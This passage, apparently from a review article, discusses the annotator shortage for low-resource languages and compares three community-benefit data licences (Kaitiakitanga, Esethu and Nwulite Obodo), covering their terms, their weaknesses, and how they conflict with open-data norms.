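Marivate's paper is a narrative review and does not count annotators or estimate how many the field needs. Most of its evidence comes from Africa, where Marivate is an active researcher. Marivate states both limits. The causes of the shortage also differ between languages. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers, so the main obstacles are probably money and training, while a language with a few hundred elderly speakers may have no more annotators to recruit at any price.

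Better pay would help in many cases. Marivate suggests long-term endowments, development funding or a share of the revenue when companies use community data. He gives Karya, an Indian organisation, as an example. Revenue sharing works only if the community has some legal control over the data.

### Licences that favour the community

A copyright licence sets the conditions under which others may use a dataset. African datasets mostly use Creative Commons licences, which give everyone the same rights. The most permissive option, CC0, gives up nearly all control, while others require credit or forbid commercial use. Critics object that a company with thousands of processors gains far more from equal access than a researcher in Nairobi. The company may also reach local users first and leave no market for local developers. Three licences try to correct this:

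| | Te Hiku Media's licence | Esethu | Nwulite Obodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Māori, New Zealand | South Africa | African researchers and lawyers |
| Who can use the data | Users the Māori guardians approve | Anyone for research, companies by agreement | Anyone who accepts the terms |
| Who has to give something back | Users of Māori data | Commercial users that are not African | Users in high-income countries |
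| What happens to the benefit | It returns to Māori | It pays for more data | The dataset's provider decides |

Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation, wrote the earliest of the three licences, the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship. Under it, holders of the recordings look after them on behalf of the people they came from, and users must return some of the benefit. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, describes it as an important forerunner of the African licences.

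*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) licenses data under two agreements. Anyone may use the data for research under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Companies need a separate commercial licence, which is free for African companies. A company counts as African if it is headquartered and registered in Africa, or if it operates elsewhere and its largest shareholding is African. All the proceeds must fund new datasets in isiXhosa or another African language.

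The first Esethu dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight people. The speakers received what the researchers call a fair rate. They get no royalties, but later income is supposed to fund more paid recording work. Training on the data reduced an existing model's errors from 35.6 to 31.0 per 100 words, though the test included only two speakers.

The forecast for Esethu's growth is much less convincing. Rajab and colleagues expect ten hours of recordings to grow to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly fees start at 1 percent of the dataset's original cost and grow by 20 percent a quarter. If new recordings cost as much per hour as the old ones, a year's fees would pay for about 1.6 more hours. The forecast would require much higher fees or much cheaper recordings.

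The Nwulite Obodo licence lets users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income use and adapt the data free of charge, provided they give credit and share their versions under the same terms. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider has specified, such as money, computing power, training or a role in developing the system. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, a Kenyan research centre that helped draft the licence, also describes limits on commercial use and on where users may distribute the data. However, Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text.

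Sorting users by country produces odd results. As of April 2026, companies in China owed nothing under the Nwulite Obodo licence, while Te Hiku Media would have to provide a benefit because New Zealand is a high-income country. Lelapa AI, the South African company behind Esethu, therefore preferred to separate Africa from the rest of the world.

It is also unclear who the "community" is. According to Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems*, Melissa Omino, one of the designers of Nwulite Obodo, distinguishes language communities, who preserve a language, from data communities, who create datasets. Under Esethu, the curators remain in charge of the dataset, and millions of isiXhosa speakers have no vote. The first Nwulite Obodo dataset contains recordings of Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. It went further than Esethu in that people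 who worked on it chose the licence in workshops, but they were a small part of the language community.

### The conflict with open data

Supporters of open data usually want anyone to be able to use it for any purpose. Charging some users conflicts with this principle and with the terms of funders who require CC0. Tarkowski argues that Nwulite Obodo is neither closed nor proprietary, because most users can still share the data freely. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned Tarkowski's report, which is sympathetic to the project, and also runs the projects that supported the licence's development.

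Special terms also make datasets harder to combine, which matters most when each one is small. Van Gassen examined more than 20 families of African text and speech collections and found that this is already a problem with standard licences. Nobody may publish a dataset that mixes "share alike" material with "non-commercial" material, because the two licences' conditions contradict each other. Wikipedia text is under a share-alike licence, so a researcher could not publish it in one dataset with Esethu's isiXhosa data. Some licences also forbid adaptations, which rules out even splitting the text into tokens or adding labels.

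The licence is also hard to enforce, because a community would have to discover that a company had trained a model on its recordings and then pay for a lawyer. Companies can also decide that isiXhosa is not worth a fee and leave it out of their products, which would hurt the speakers the licence is meant to help. A community can bargain more effectively when its data is hard to replace and a company needs it to enter a large market.

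By April 2026, only the Dholuo dataset used the Nwulite Obodo licence, so there is little evidence of how it works in practice. But without such a licence, researchers may not release their data at all. Nekoto and other researchers had earlier collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo in Namibia, with English translations. They did not release the sentences because they could not find a licence that would benefit the people who had made the data. A licence that charged foreign companies would at least have let other researchers use them.
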